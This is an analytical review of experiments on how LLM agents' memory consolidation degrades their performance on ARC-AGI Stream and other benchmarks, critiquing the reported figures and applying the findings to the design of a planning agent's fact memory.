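The most detailed experiments use ARC-AGI Stream, a set of generated puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and writes a program that applies it. Each puzzle has one of seven operations and belongs to one of six families, which determine the objects the rule applies to. For example, one puzzle might recolour the largest object, and another might mark the centre of every object inside a frame. The researchers know the family and solution of every puzzle, so they can tell whether a bad lesson came from bad experience or bad writing.

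GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without a memory. Zhang and colleagues then streamed the same puzzles, with correct solutions, through the memory updates and tested the model on them again. It solved 10 of the 19 (52.6%) in one run and 55.8% on average over ten runs, so it failed on roughly 46%, the figure in their introduction. Their abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, which is roughly the share the model still solved, and their web summary contains the same error.

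The comparison with 100% overstates the damage. The researchers had picked these 19 puzzles because the model had solved them, but a model that solves a puzzle once may not solve it every time. A second test used all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its runs without memory. An epoch is one pass through the puzzles.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
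|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 (100%) |
| After 1 epoch | 55.1% | 22 of 33 (66.7%) |
| After 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 of 33 (60.6%) |

These figures also imply that the model averaged at most about 65% on the original 19 puzzles, because the other 14 must average at least 50% and the overall average is 58.5%. If both tests used the same settings, 65% is a fairer baseline than 100%. Memory written in one pass scored 70.0% on the 19 puzzles over ten runs, so it apparently did no harm, while streaming lowered the score by at most about 9 points. The 14-point gap between one pass and streaming is too large to be chance.

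In the larger test, the 100% in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. But the selection can't explain the fall to 66.7%, because the model has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row on a puzzle it solves half the time.

Most of this loss doesn't show in the average, which had fallen by only 3.4 points after one epoch even though the model could no longer solve a third of the puzzles. It solved the remaining 22 about 83% of the time. The memory had apparently caused the failures but made the model more reliable on some of the other puzzles.

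### Adding, deleting and editing

Zhang and colleagues investigated which part of the update causes the damage by restricting what the model could do with its lessons. They presented 400 puzzles one at a time, then tested GPT-5.4 on new puzzles from the same families.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite any lesson | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
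| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%.

Zhang and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that editing lessons in place is the most damaging step. Banning edits gained only 7 points, while hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. With batches of eight puzzles, hiding the lessons didn't help. The three middle rows of their table also seem to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, so small differences mean little.

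Deletion helps more consistently. Letting the model delete lessons but not edit them raised accuracy from 50% to 64% with single puzzles and from 56% to 66% with batches of eight. LWM-Planner could easily work this way. The model would return the numbers of the entries to remove, and the program would delete them and leave the rest unchanged.

Larger batches helped too. When the model had to consolidate at every step, it scored 43.2% with single puzzles and 59.0% with batches of 32. With batches of 8 or 32, accuracy was higher after 400 puzzles than after 100, so the rise and fall doesn't always occur.

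Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so the prompt's length did not cause the loss. A better prompt for the solver recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy on the original puzzles from 47.9% to 66.3%, but it did so by telling the model to treat its lessons as tentative hints.

### Letting the agent choose

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent one store for raw episodes and one for lessons. At each step it could keep an episode, delete an entry or consolidate episodes into a lesson. They compared this agent with one that had to consolidate at every step and couldn't keep its episodes.

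The agent that could choose whether to consolidate quickly filled its store of episodes and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, it generally solved more puzzles than the agent that had to consolidate. Most of the benefit came from the episodes. When the agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory. Without the option to write lessons, it did at least as well as before.

The abstract reports that choosing doubles accuracy, but the averages over ten runs are less clear. With single puzzles, the agent with a choice scored 49.0% at step 400, against 43.2% for the agent without one. With batches of eight, it scored lower, at 39.8% against 47.8%. These runs may have tested only the lessons, which would explain why their results differ from the abstract's.

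The researchers also gave four newer models full control of their memories through OpenCode, a general coding agent, so each model could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues write that every model ends at or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 ends 8 points above it. The best score is the highest of several measurements on 50 puzzles, so some decline from it is likely by chance. The 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain that way. Chance also likely explains some of the decline in a test of seven published memory systems, in which every system fell from its best score in at least one setting.

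### How a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. The first is misgrouping, in which the model combines episodes that have little in common. One lesson about objects inside a frame was to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour. Comparing shapes and marking with a colour come from different families of puzzles, and no family uses the combined rule. The model can tell the families apart, but when it could choose what to keep, it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six families.

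The second mechanism is the loss of the conditions under which a lesson applies. A lesson from ScienceWorld recommends a lighter, a fire or an oven for tasks that require a substance to change state. It no longer mentions that this advice is good for melting but wrong for freezing. Over a sequence of 15 tasks, an agent that kept adding to one shared memory ended 203 points behind an agent that wrote a new memory for each task.

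The third mechanism is overfitting to a narrow range of experience. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the agent still solved the same puzzles but failed on slight variations. To illustrate this, the researchers followed a lesson about recolouring the largest object through 50 rewrites. The first version gave maximum size as an example of what to look for. The last was an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute. This lesson became too vague rather than too closely fitted to its examples, so it illustrates the second mechanism better than the third.

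In their web summary, Zhang and colleagues suggest that details disappear because the model generates each rewrite from its previous text, so the memory drifts towards what the model predicts a good lesson would look like. Surprising details, they say, are the most likely to drop out. This would explain the vague lesson about recolouring, but they don't test the explanation directly.

A readable memory makes some of these faults easy to repair. In WebShop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying the product. After the researchers removed it, the agent succeeded more often.

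### Do atomic facts wear out in the same way?

These results apply only partly to LWM-Planner. The agent's memory describes one lake or one household, so the model has fewer chances to mix up different kinds of task. On a board that never changes, "(1,0) is a hole" is true without conditions, so compression can't drop any. The model is also prompted to copy facts, whereas a model that consolidates lessons has to write something new.

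The risk is greatest during merging, when the model combines entries or drops those that a general statement seems to cover. It then makes the same kind of judgement as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. A summary of a column full of holes could omit a surprising detail such as "(2,3) is ice". Facts about households are more vulnerable than facts about tiles, since "the drawer opens" may be true only with a key.

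Compression would also affect facts differently from lessons. A reader may notice that a lesson has become vague, but a short fact is more likely to be either intact or missing. On the lake, a program could measure the losses by comparing each compressed list with the previous one and with the true map.

### Why compress at all

Raw episodes accumulate without limit, and rereading them all would be wasteful. On the lake, fifty walks along the safe route produce 300 lines of log that repeat the same six moves. At roughly 40 tokens per line, the log takes 12,000 tokens, compared with about 120 for the 16 facts. A planner that makes up to 169 calls per move would read up to about 2 million tokens of old episodes before each step.

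More episodes don't necessarily help. Three models scored about 2 points lower when the number of solved puzzles in the prompt increased from 400 to 1,200.

Raw episodes also transfer poorly. The agent has to combine pieces of several episodes to plan a route it has never walked, whereas a list of facts has those pieces already combined.

Some of these experiments compressed even the "raw" episodes. In ALFWorld, the researchers compared lessons with logs that a model had summarised one episode at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent succeeded 91% of the time with all the summarised logs and 52% with no memory. It succeeded 75% of the time with lessons from ACE, a method that maintains a playbook of advice. So summarising each episode once left enough information for the agent to do well. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, lessons sometimes worked better than logs. Claude Haiku 4.5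 completed 74% of its tasks with ACE and at most 70% with logs.

### Reversible and irreversible compression

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) treats every kind of memory compression as a rate-distortion problem. The rate is the size of the memory, and the distortion is how much worse the model does its task because of what was left out. The aim is to minimize distortion within a fixed memory size.

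They derive a lower limit on the probability of error, P, for any memory that is too small for its task:

P ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

H is the uncertainty about the answer before consulting the memory, B is the size of the memory (both in bits), and N is the number of possible answers. On the 4×4 lake, the guaranteed path can take 20 equally likely forms, so H is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An agent with a 2-bit memory must then be wrong about the path at least 31% of the time. This limit is loose, because 2 bits can distinguish only four cases, so the agent would actually be wrong at least 80% of the time. But the limit applies to any form of memory, however it is worded.

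How far a memory can be compressed depends on the question the agent will use it to answer. An agent that only has to choose its first move needs a single bit, to distinguish right from down. Compression done before the question is known must keep enough information to answer any question that might come up. LWM-Planner compresses its facts between episodes, when nobody knows whether the ice at (2,3) will melt and make the hole at (3,2) important.

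The survey therefore distinguishes reversible from irreversible compression. Two methods for managing a language model's cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read, show the difference. H2O deletes the entries that have received the least attention, so it can't recover them if they become important later. Quest keeps every entry and loads only those that seem relevant to the current step, which reduces reading time but not storage.

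Colaco and Lahjouji predict that repeated irreversible summaries make an agent's errors grow at an increasing rate, while the errors of an agent that can retrieve the originals stay flat. On ARC-AGI Stream, accuracy with raw episodes didn't decline, which fits the prediction for agents that keep the originals. The results fit the prediction of accelerating errors less well, because with single puzzles and forced consolidation, accuracy fell from 51.8% at step 100 to 41.0% at step 200 but had stopped declining by step 400, when it was 43.2%.

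### Keeping the episodes behind the facts

LWM-Planner's compression is irreversible because the program clears its record of an episode when the next one begins, leaving only the facts. Saving the records would take very little storage, since a run of 300 steps fits in 300 lines of text, and they would not have to go into any prompt.

If the original episodes are kept, a program could check each deletion against them. Before removing "(3,2) is a hole", it could search for the coordinates, find the fall in episode 5 and keep the entry. The model could also occasionally rebuild the list from the original episodes instead of rewriting its last version. One pass worked better than streaming, which suggests that rebuilding would do less damage, at least if the model doesn't have to read too many different kinds of episode together.

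The program could also compress less often. Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents consolidate only when there is a reason to, rather than after every episode. For LWM-Planner, an obvious reason would be that the list no longer fits into the prompt. One fact for each tile takes about 120 tokens on the 4×4 lake and 480 on the 8×8 lake, well below the budget of 1,500. On these boards, the agent only needs to remove duplicates.

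Saved episodes help only if something prompts the agent to look at them. When "(3,2) is a hole" is missing from the list, the simulator predicts ice, and nothing in the prediction indicates that a record of the fall exists. On the lake, a program could look up the coordinates before every simulated move, but in a household it could easily miss the right episode.

The experiments on ARC-AGI Stream don't show how well this arrangement would work, because the retained episodes were in the solver's prompt instead of in reserve. The solver scored only a few points higher with both lessons and episodes than with episodes alone.
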